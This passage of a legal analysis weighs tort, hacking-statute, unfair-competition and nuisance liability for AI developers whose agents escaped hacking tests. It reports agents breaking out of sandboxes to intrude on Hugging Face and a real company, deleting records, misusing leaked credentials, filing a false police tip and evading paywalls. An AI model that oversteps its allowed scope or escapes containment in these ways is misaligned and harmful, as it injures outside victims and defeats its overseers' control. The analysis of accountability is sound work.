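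Where the harm occurs could also matter. New York's highest court took much the same approach as California's after part of an office tower collapsed and closed several blocks of Manhattan. French law, however, has no general bar on pure economic loss, so a victim in Paris would have good reason to argue that French law applies.

### When an intrusion counts as damage to a computer

A hacked company could also sue for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers intentional interference with movable property such as a car or a server. The owner generally has to prove some harm, which isn't required for trespass to land.

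In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court applied this requirement to computers. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over 21 months. The court rejected Intel's claim because the emails neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. It refused to count the employees' lost time, since employees are not their company's property. It also refused to count the time Intel's staff spent trying to block the emails, because a claimant could then create an injury by spending money to prevent one.

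A system can be impaired without being destroyed. The court contrasted Hamidi's emails with automated dialling that left some of a phone company's subscribers without a line, and with bulk spam that used up storage and processing power. In another case, a company's software visited eBay's website about 100,000 times a day. These visits made up at most 2% of the requests eBay received, but the trial judge feared that others would do the same if the law allowed it. But a momentary loss of use is not enough, and the owner must be able to estimate what the loss cost.

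Claude Opus 4.7 probably did the kind of damage that trespass to chattels requires when it deleted records from a real company's database. Copying a file is different, because the owner keeps the original and the server still works. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is even closer to the emails in Intel v. Hamidi, because the model sent it through a public form that worked normally.

Hamidi did not breach any security barrier, so the owner of a server that was broken into has an additional argument. A server that an intruder has controlled is not safe to rely on until someone has checked or rebuilt it, so the owner can claim that it lost value and use even if every file is intact.

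Intent may be harder to prove than damage. Traditionally, the defendant has to intend the contact with the property but does not need to know whose property it is. Someone who drives off in a stranger's car cannot defend themselves by saying they thought it was their own. Anthropic's tests come closest to this, because the company wanted its model to break into a target and the model attacked a real company whose web domain matched the target's. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to touch nothing outside the sandbox, so Hugging Face would have to show that the staff were substantially certain the agents would reach outside it, or persuade a court to treat the agents' aims as OpenAI's own.

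### A bill for an invented break-in

Suppose a model escapes from a hacking test and breaks into the computer systems of a machine parts wholesaler. It deletes order records, copies a file of personal details about 20,000 people, and takes the online shop offline for two days. The losses total $850,000.

| Loss | Amount | Negligence | Trespass to chattels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators | $180,000 | Likely, if deleted records count as damaged property | Likely for tracing the damage, but not for preventing another attack |
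| Restoring records and rebuilding servers | $120,000 | Likely, on the same condition | Likely |
| Profit lost during the shutdown | $90,000 | Likely, on the same condition | Likely, as loss of use |
| Profit lost later because customers lost confidence | $150,000 | Possible, but hard to prove | Doubtful |
| Notifying the 20,000 people and paying for credit monitoring | $60,000 | Uncertain | Unlikely |
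| Customers' own losses while they waited for parts | $250,000 | Unlikely | No |

The $120,000 repair cost is evidence of property damage. Financial loss that follows from damage to the claimant's own property is not pure economic loss, so the damage also supports the claims for the investigation and the shutdown. If the model had only copied the file, the wholesaler might have spent just as much on investigators and recovered nothing under either tort. California's computer crime statute, which has its own rules on recoverable costs, would then matter far more.

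Even the losses that the wholesaler can probably recover have limits. It cannot recover the cost of better security than it had before. Its lost profit is the value of the missing sales minus the costs it saved by not making them, and orders that customers only postponed do not count. To recover the $150,000, it would have to show that customers left because of the break-in. In *Hamidi*, the court also doubted that lost customer goodwill is an injury to a computer.

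The wholesaler's customers lost the $250,000, and they are in much the same position as the shops near the gas leak. If the wholesaler's contracts require it to compensate them, it could try to recover the money from the developer, but it would face the same objection.

The exposed file could lead to claims by the wholesaler and by the people listed in it. California law requires a business to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information an intruder has acquired, so the wholesaler has little choice about spending much of the $60,000. But this cost results from copying, which is harder to present as property damage than deletion. The people in the file may have suffered only worry and a higher risk of fraud, and courts rarely award negligence damages for a risk that has not materialised. If a criminal then steals someone's savings, that person has a real loss and could cite *Dittman*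 in support, but would still have to overcome the rule against pure economic loss.

### From the test to the loss

The claimant must also show that the developer's carelessness caused each loss. California juries consider whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the but-for test, it normally was not if the same harm would have happened anyway.

Several mistakes can each pass this test. The break-in at the wholesaler might have needed an unmonitored evaluation, an open internet connection and a password that an employee had left in public view. If any one of these had been missing, the model would have failed. The developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that other people's mistakes contributed. It would have a stronger defence if it could show that criminals had already destroyed the same records, because the wholesaler would then have lost them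 anyway.

The general type of harm must also be foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the agent's exact steps. The wholesaler could probably show this, because intrusion and deleted files are obvious dangers of a hacking test. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this general approach helps to establish a duty of care but argues that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

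A superseding cause is a later event so extraordinary that the original wrongdoer is no longer legally responsible for what follows. California courts consider how unusual the later conduct was, whether the defendant had reason to expect it, and whether it led to a different kind of harm. Suppose the model puts the wholesaler's passwords in an outside storage account, as OpenAI's agents did with stolen credentials, and a criminal finds them and demands a ransom. A court would probably hold the developer liable along with the criminal, even though the criminal acted deliberately, because misuse by criminals is the main reason exposed passwords are dangerous. If an angry employee used the confusion to burn down the warehouse, the developer could probably avoid liability for the fire.

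### The defence that AB 316 removes

In California, a developer cannot argue that the model itself was the superseding cause because it chose the target without being told to. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers a testing partner that used the model as well as the company that built it.

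Lawmakers were mostly guarding against a future problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It described an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

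TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The California Legislature clarified the text in September 2025, before passing it. A defendant may still use any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The developer in the invented case could argue that the records were already lost, that a careful tester could not have foreseen this kind of harm, or that its testing partner had misconfigured the machine.

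These arguments can closely resemble the one the law forbids. OpenAI cannot tell a jury that it owes nothing because the agents acted on their own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did, using much of the same evidence. Yao reads the law as barring autonomy only as a standalone defence. This suggests that judges will have to control what lawyers ask juries to conclude from a model's choices, more than whether juries hear about those choices.

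AB 316 also leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged. This could be important in a lawsuit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group cites section 1714.46 to argue that the company is responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

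The section removes an excuse, but it does not make every act of an agent an act of the company. The nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI itself broke the law, just as a claimant in trespass must still prove intent. Because the nonprofit wants court orders rather than damages, its case is unlikely to settle which losses a victim can recover.

### Dividing the bill

Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), California has used pure comparative negligence. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the claimant's award is reduced by the claimant's share. Even a claimant who was 90% at fault can recover 10% of their losses. In many other states, a claimant who was mostly to blame gets nothing, and in a few, any fault at all defeats the claim.

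Suppose that the jury in the wholesaler's case accepts the three most likely items, which total $390,000. It puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the testing partner, 10% on a software supplier and 20% on the wholesaler:

$390,000 × (100% − 20%) = $312,000

A testing partner's share of the blame would depend on what it controlled. Irregular operated the environments in Anthropic's tests, and for one of them it had invented a company whose name matched a real web domain. A jury could reasonably blame both Irregular and Anthropic for the open internet connection, since either could have checked it.

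The case against a software supplier is usually weaker, because a flaw does not by itself prove negligence. JFrog, the maker of the package server, would be at fault only if it had failed to take reasonable care in writing, testing or repairing its product. It could also argue that the product is meant for managing software, not for containing an AI model that hacks. The case would be stronger against a supplier that knew of a flaw and left it unrepaired for months.

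Section 1714 reduces liability when victims bring an injury on themselves through "want of ordinary care". A company that ignored an available security update for a year would probably lose more of its award than one whose system had a flaw nobody knew about. Hugging Face users had exposed the credentials, so OpenAI would have to show that Hugging Face should have found and cancelled them or fixed its own flaws sooner. Hugging Face could answer that it detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, as KQED reported. This would also help it against any claim that it failed to limit its losses.

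Under Proposition 51, which California voters approved in 1986, defendants remain jointly liable for economic damages, such as repair costs and lost business. The wholesaler could therefore collect the full $312,000 from the developer, even though the developer was only 50% at fault. The developer could then seek $78,000 from the testing partner and $39,000 from the supplier, unless an indemnity agreement between them provides otherwise.

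Each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for distress. If a model read a person's private messages, that person might have to pursue every defendant separately for those damages.

Joint liability may not fully protect the wholesaler if one defendant is bankrupt. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) cites *Ambriz v. Kress*, a 1983 California appeal decision that divided an insolvent defendant's share between another defendant and the claimant in proportion to their fault. If the testing partner could not pay its $78,000, the wholesaler would bear a quarter of that sum under this approach, because it holds 20 of the remaining 80 percentage points of fault. Its award would fall by $19,500 to $292,500.

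### Jurors who blame the machine

A jury cannot assign a percentage of the blame to an AI model, but some jurors may want to. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to this blame in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each judged two of four invented incidents: a kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data.

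Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and could revise their answers while a calculator showed the result.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case, and they did so in 97 of the 389 judgments that passed an attention check. When they could no longer blame the AI, they moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user, instead of all of it to the company that deployed the AI, in 71 of those 97 judgments (73%). They moved blame to the victim in 23 judgments, to the user in 31, and to both in 17.

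Some of this is arithmetic, because everyone's share rises if a participant removes the AI and scales up the other shares to reach 100%. Nguyen and colleagues corrected for that and still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). For example, one participant at first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. With $390,000 in losses, that 15-point increase would cost the victim $58,500.

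A developer that tests its own model is both the deployer and the user, so blame shifted to the user would often stay with the developer or fall on its testing partner. Blame shifted to the victim is more of a concern, and this shift occurred in 40 of the 97 judgments before the correction and in 13 of 95 after it. AB 316 does not prevent it, because a defendant may still argue that the victim was careless, and jurors can raise the victim's share of the blame without mentioning the machine.

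The experiment is only a rough guide to a real trial. Participants read short descriptions without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors, and none of the cases involved a hacking test. The closest case was the one about deleted data, in which the victim had ignored emails recommending backups. Participants assigned some fault to the AI in 37% of their judgments of that case.

Few participants changed their minds when they learned the financial consequences of their percentages. Some were told about rules with a threshold, such as one that denies a victim any money at 50% fault. Under such rules, 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. Across all the rules, the chance of a result on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One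 participant lowered the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, while giving the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable. California already does this for economic damages, so their proposal would change little for a hacked business there. They acknowledge that joint liability does not help when blame shifts only to the victim.

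## Do hacking and nuisance laws apply to a model that breaks in by itself?

If a model copies a company's files without damaging them, the company may recover nothing in negligence, even if it spent heavily on investigators. Hacking statutes cover such costs, but legislators wrote them for people who break into computers on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have wanted a model to enter a stranger's server. Those who have sued over the 2026 incidents therefore also rely on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which depend less on what a company intended.

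### What federal law treats as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects almost every computer connected to the internet, including many outside the United States. Four of its offences could apply to a test that goes wrong. They differ in the state of mind they require about the intrusion and about the resulting harm.

| Provision | What the defendant does | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the harm |
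|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Enters a computer without authorization and obtains information | Intent | None required |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sends a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knowledge | Intent |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Enters without authorization and causes damage | Intent | Recklessness |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Enters without authorization and causes damage and loss | Intent | None required |

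Damage here means that data or a system has become less intact or less available. As in trespass, deleting records fits this definition better than copying a file does. But the (a)(2) offence requires only that the intruder obtain information.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It described liability as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, which depends on which parts of a system a person may enter and not on their reasons for entering.

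The agents' access to Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Users had left some credentials in public view, but finding a credential does not give anyone permission to use it, and the agents also exploited flaws in the company's systems. The ban on unauthorized access probably does not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because anyone can fill in the tip form. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that the ban probably does not apply to web pages open to everyone, and the falsity of the tip does not make the form any less open. Claude's evasion of restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token is harder to classify. A court would need to know whether the site actually blocked the model or only told visitors to pay.

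### Who can sue under the federal statute

Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue the violator. Most businesses would qualify by showing losses of at least $5,000 within one year. Other claimants can qualify without losses that large, for example if the intrusion injured someone, threatened public health or safety, or interfered with medical care. The claimant has two years from the intrusion or the discovery of the damage to sue.

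The definition of loss covers the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. The machine parts wholesaler in the earlier example could therefore claim the $180,000 it paid outside investigators, even if the model had only copied a file. It could also claim the $90,000 it lost while its shop was offline, but probably not the $150,000 it lost later as customers left. The open-source maintainer who spent an afternoon dealing with AISI's agents would fall well short of $5,000.

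The same section bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. JFrog could use this bar if a victim sued it under the CFAA over the flaw in its package server. OpenAI might also argue that a complaint about a leaky sandbox is a complaint about negligent software design. Hugging Face could reply that it was suing over a break-in, but this reply would be weaker the more its case relied on OpenAI's poor precautions. The bar does not affect negligence claims under state law.

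### Must the company intend the break-in?

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see the recklessness provision as a plausible way to hold a developer liable. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they argue that a company may recklessly disregard a known risk if it runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. This could well describe OpenAI's test. But recklessness in that provision concerns only the damage. The claimant must first prove that OpenAI intentionally entered Hugging Face's computers, and a badly run test does not prove that.

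Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 federal appeals decision. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in November 1988 to show how weak computer security was. He had designed it to spread without disturbing the machines it entered, but it copied itself much faster than he expected, and computers at universities and military sites across the country crashed or stopped responding. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but the court upheld his conviction because the statute required intent only for the access.

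The other main example is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car owner sued, alleging that a remote software update had damaged the car's electronics, which Porsche had not intended. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. The ruling let the claim go forward but did not establish that Porsche had broken the law.

*Morris* helps a claimant because Morris did not choose each computer his program entered or direct its steps, so a defendant cannot escape the statute just because a program picked the victims. But Morris meant his program to enter strangers' computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to customers' cars, even though neither expected the damage. OpenAI's case is different because it did not expect the intrusion.

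The statute's history also favours OpenAI. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in part of the Act. A Senate report said prosecutors should focus on people who show "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization" rather than those who stumble into someone else's files.

Anthropic's position is slightly different, because it did want its model to break into something. In the matching-domain case, the people running the test believed the target was a mock company. A mistake about who owns the property is no defence under the trespass rules described earlier, but it probably is under the CFAA, which requires intent to enter without authorization. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed opioids, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendants knew or intended that their prescriptions were unauthorized. If courts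 read the CFAA in the same way, a tester who honestly believes a target is fictional lacks the necessary intent.

### Whose intent counts

A claimant could try to avoid this problem by relying on the agents' intent. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* observes that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. It cites *The Phantom Agent*, a Stanford white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions, without deciding whether it has a mind. Under that approach, the models' written reasoning would provide plenty of evidence of intent. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit's complaint against OpenAI cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical".

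Even if a court accepted that a model can have intent, it would still need a reason to treat that intent as the company's. A company answers for its employees partly because they are legal persons acting on its behalf, and a model is not a legal person. The CFAA is also a criminal statute, and the Ninth Circuit held in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009) that its words mean the same in civil and criminal cases. A judge who attributed the agents' intent to OpenAI in a suit for damages would therefore make it easier to convict developers whose staff had tried to prevent the intrusion. Courts normally resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

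Above the Law concludes that OpenAI and its staff have "a very good case" against criminal responsibility. It compares removing a model's guardrails to removing a car's brakes for a crash test. The comparison supports turning off the filters, which the test required. It gives less support to the restart on 7 July, because anyone running a crash test must also make sure the car cannot leave the track.

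A recent Ninth Circuit ruling clarifies who "accesses" a website through an AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for customers, and won an order blocking the agent. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity's tool had accessed its servers in violation of hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court regarded the user as the one who accesses a site through the agent. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

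This reasoning protects companies that supply agents for other people to use, but it protects developers less during their own tests. No customer directed OpenAI's agents. OpenAI ran them on its own systems for its own purposes, so it is the obvious user. Anthropic could argue that Irregular was the user in the tests of Anthropic's models, since Irregular operated the environments. A claimant who showed that the developer was the user would still have to prove intent.

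### When ignorance is no excuse

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the agent is the user's tool. If a user gives a capable agent vague instructions and it breaks in somewhere, a court may have to decide whether the break-in was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part in it. Intent is hardest to prove when the agent does something neither its developer nor its operator anticipated.

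OpenAI's test falls somewhere between the last two. It gave the agents a hacking task but wanted them to stay in the sandbox. Alston & Bird add that ignored warnings, disabled controls or similar earlier incidents could change the analysis. The events of May and June are therefore relevant here as well as in negligence, but the CFAA requires much more than carelessness. The warnings would have to show that OpenAI's staff intended the agents to enter other people's computers or, on a broader view of intent, were practically certain that they would.

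Courts sometimes treat a defendant as knowing a fact that it took care not to learn. The Supreme Court defined this doctrine, called willful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Weak monitoring does not meet this test unless someone chose it in order to remain ignorant. OpenAI investigated the compromised server and reported the flaw to JFrog in early July, which is hard to reconcile with willful blindness. An instruction to stop checking where the agents' traffic went would be much stronger evidence. But even that would establish only knowledge, and the CFAA's access offences require intent.

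On the published facts, a federal claim over the Hugging Face attack looks difficult. It would be much stronger if internal messages showed that staff knew agents were inside a third party's system and let them continue, because OpenAI could no longer call the intrusion a surprise from that point.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives federal prosecutors a new reason to examine such cases. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the order covers the federal statutes on identity fraud and wire fraud as well as the CFAA. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use the data for a criminal or other unlawful purpose. But Alston & Bird note that the order does not expand the CFAA, so a prosecutor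 would still have to prove the same intent. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they lowered safeguards, what containment they relied on and who approved it, because such a record can help rebut a charge of recklessness.

British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes people who know that their access is unauthorised. It also covers reckless damage, but only if the person knew that the act causing it was unauthorised. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, raises the question of whether carelessly or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm online should be an offence.

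### California's hacking law

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code, suits a claimant better because its main offences require knowledge instead of intent. One of them also covers knowingly and without permission causing a computer "to be accessed", so the claimant need not show that OpenAI itself accessed the computer.

Under California's Penal Code, acting knowingly means being aware of the relevant facts, even without realising that the conduct is illegal. A manager who learned that an agent was inside a stranger's database and left it running would probably meet that standard, whatever they wanted to happen. Willful blindness is also a more useful argument under a statute that requires knowledge. But a company that did not know about the intrusion until it was over did not knowingly cause it. OpenAI says it traced the problem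 to its agents on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Other incidents may therefore matter more than that attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents in May on RubyGems, a software registry, and intrusions into Australian government websites. These came to light only after July. If documents show that someone at OpenAI knew about one of them earlier, the tests OpenAI ran after that will be much harder to defend.

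The California statute also lets victims recover more money. It has no $5,000 minimum, and the owner of a computer can recover what it reasonably spent to verify whether the intruder had altered or deleted anything. The wholesaler could therefore recover much of its bill for investigators even if they found no damage. A court may also award attorney's fees, as well as punitive damages if a willful violation involved malice, fraud or oppression. The owner has three years from the intrusion or its discovery to sue.

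### A suit by a group that nobody hacked

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, did not own or use any of the hacked computers. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue directly under section 502, so LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A claimant can show that a practice was unlawful by proving that it violated another statute.

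LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST will most need evidence for this claim about knowledge. AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing in defence that its agents acted on their own, but it does not prove what anyone at the company knew.

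LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair because the company makes outsiders bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. This argument does not require proof of hacking. California's appeal courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, and under that test OpenAI could argue that hacking tests help it protect the public. Others require the alleged unfairness to be closely connected to a policy already in legislation.

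A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the complaint, LASST's staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. That may be enough under *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue a health insurer after the association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The court held that an organisation may sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, but it cannot count time spent on the lawsuit.

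OpenAI can argue that LASST normally briefs people about dangerous technology, so the attack did not divert its staff from other work. LASST would have to identify the projects its staff put aside. Suing in state court probably mattered, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court by gathering information and campaigning against a defendant's actions.

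LASST has asked the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents, and to make the company pay attorney's fees. The order would mostly repeat existing law, and it would not cover an escape that nobody at OpenAI knew about. But OpenAI could be punished for contempt if it disobeyed. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

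LASST must also show that the harm is likely to recur, so its complaint cites the other incidents. OpenAI will point to the controls it added after July. It has conceded that the attack was serious but denies that the suit has any merit. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. Hugging Face could sue much more easily, since it owned the computers and bore the cost of the response.

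### California's own case against OpenAI

The Attorney General's suit of 16 November avoids the question of standing because public prosecutors can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. They can also obtain civil penalties, which private claimants cannot. The complaint also alleges public nuisance. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title page lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Penalties go to the government, so the suit would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

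In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, and that affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, meaning that its harm outweighs its social usefulness. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended any break-in. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous, and they had to pay to have it removed. Their liability depended on knowing about the hazard, and OpenAI ran its hacking tests to measure a hazard.

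The state may find it harder to show that the problem affects the public, because a break-in at one company looks more like a private wrong. The California Attorney General answers this by describing OpenAI's testing as a continuing threat to "any computer or network connected to the internet". The complaint refers to attacks on databases of widely used code, on public information websites and on foreign government databases that hold health information. Barmann reports that it also lists power grids, hospitals and financial institutions as systems that rogue agents could disrupt. Courts have long been willing to treat a dangerous activity as a nuisance before it causes a disaster, but a judge would want evidence that the danger to these systems is real and current.

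The state's best evidence of a continuing danger is the allegation of more than 80 losses of control during testing, but the strength of that evidence depends on what counted as a loss of control. An agent opening a forbidden webpage would be much weaker evidence than an agent entering a hospital's records. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents, so neither the public nor the court can yet tell how many affected outsiders.

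If the state proves a nuisance, the court can order OpenAI to remove the danger. This should be easier than removing lead paint from thousands of houses, because OpenAI controls its test environments. A judge could require outside inspection or continuous monitoring, or forbid certain tests until the company seals its sandbox. OpenAI may argue that it already removed the danger by blocking outbound traffic from the relevant research workloads on 20 July. The state would then have to show that similar weaknesses remain elsewhere.

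The unfair competition claim could succeed even if the nuisance claim failed. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that the statements were likely to deceive people. It does not have to show that anyone relied on them or that OpenAI intended a break-in. OpenAI could respond that it described its general approach and never promised a perfect sandbox. The exact wording and date of each statement will matter, particularly for statements published after OpenAI's staff discovered the compromised server on 4 and 5 July.

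Penalties can reach $2,500 for each violation, so the method of counting is important. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be small for a company of OpenAI's size:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

Penalties for misleading statements can be far larger, because courts may count every communication that reached the public as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of brochures, web pages and other materials.

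At a press conference, Bonta summarised his case as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". OpenAI replied that it takes misalignment (its term for the rogue incidents) seriously and will keep sharing information with his office. Both statements are positions in a dispute, not findings about what happened.

### Other cases

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reports. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

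Four advocacy groups filed the most ambitious suit on 12 November, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. LASST's Whitmer is one of their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

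That request goes far beyond making tests safer, and the groups will need separate evidence against each company. Their complaint opens with incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and the evasion of a paywall around Georgia's vote count data. Evidence that those two companies ran unsafe tests would not prove that Google, Meta or SpaceX did.

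## When could a developer be liable without being at fault?

A developer that took every reasonable precaution is not negligent, and one that never wanted or expected a break-in will usually defeat a hacking claim. Such a developer could still have to pay damages under strict liability. American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and defective products, and several lawmakers want statutes that would make it easier to hold AI developers liable.

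The rule on dangerous activities grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly, and the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. Hiring specialists did not protect him, which matters to a company like Anthropic that has a partner run its tests.

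### Is a hacking test like blasting?

American courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. California courts use the six factors in section 520 of the Second Restatement. The judge, not the jury, weighs them, and no single factor is decisive. The outcome depends heavily on how broadly the judge describes the activity.

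| Factor | Testing a strong hacking model with its filters off | Developing AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | High if the model can reach live networks, low if it cannot | Low for most systems, disputed for the most capable |
| Harm likely to be great | Modest so far, but the next victim could be a hospital | Anything from a wrong answer to a catastrophe |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed | Varies too much between systems for one answer |
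| Activity is uncommon | Yes, few organisations do it | Less clear, since many firms build AI |
| Activity does not suit its location | Yes, if the test machines can reach outsiders' systems | Little bearing |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed, because the tests guide later protections | Hard to show |

Hacking tests fit these factors better than AI development does. A judge could hold that such a test is abnormally dangerous without ruling on chatbots or medical software.

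Published figures on the risk vary widely. Anthropic's July review found a break-in in roughly one of every 23,500 runs, while AISI's agents went outside the scope of their test in about 8% of runs. The figures measure different things, because AISI had left internet access on and counted minor actions as well as break-ins. But the gap suggests that the risk depends largely on how the tester sets up the test, which is an argument for leaving these cases to negligence law.

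In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a 1990 federal appeals decision, Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a company strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The clean-up cost nearly $1 million, but Posner reasoned that careful maintenance and inspection of the car would have prevented the leak. Anthropic's open internet connection is similar, since a simple check would have revealed it.

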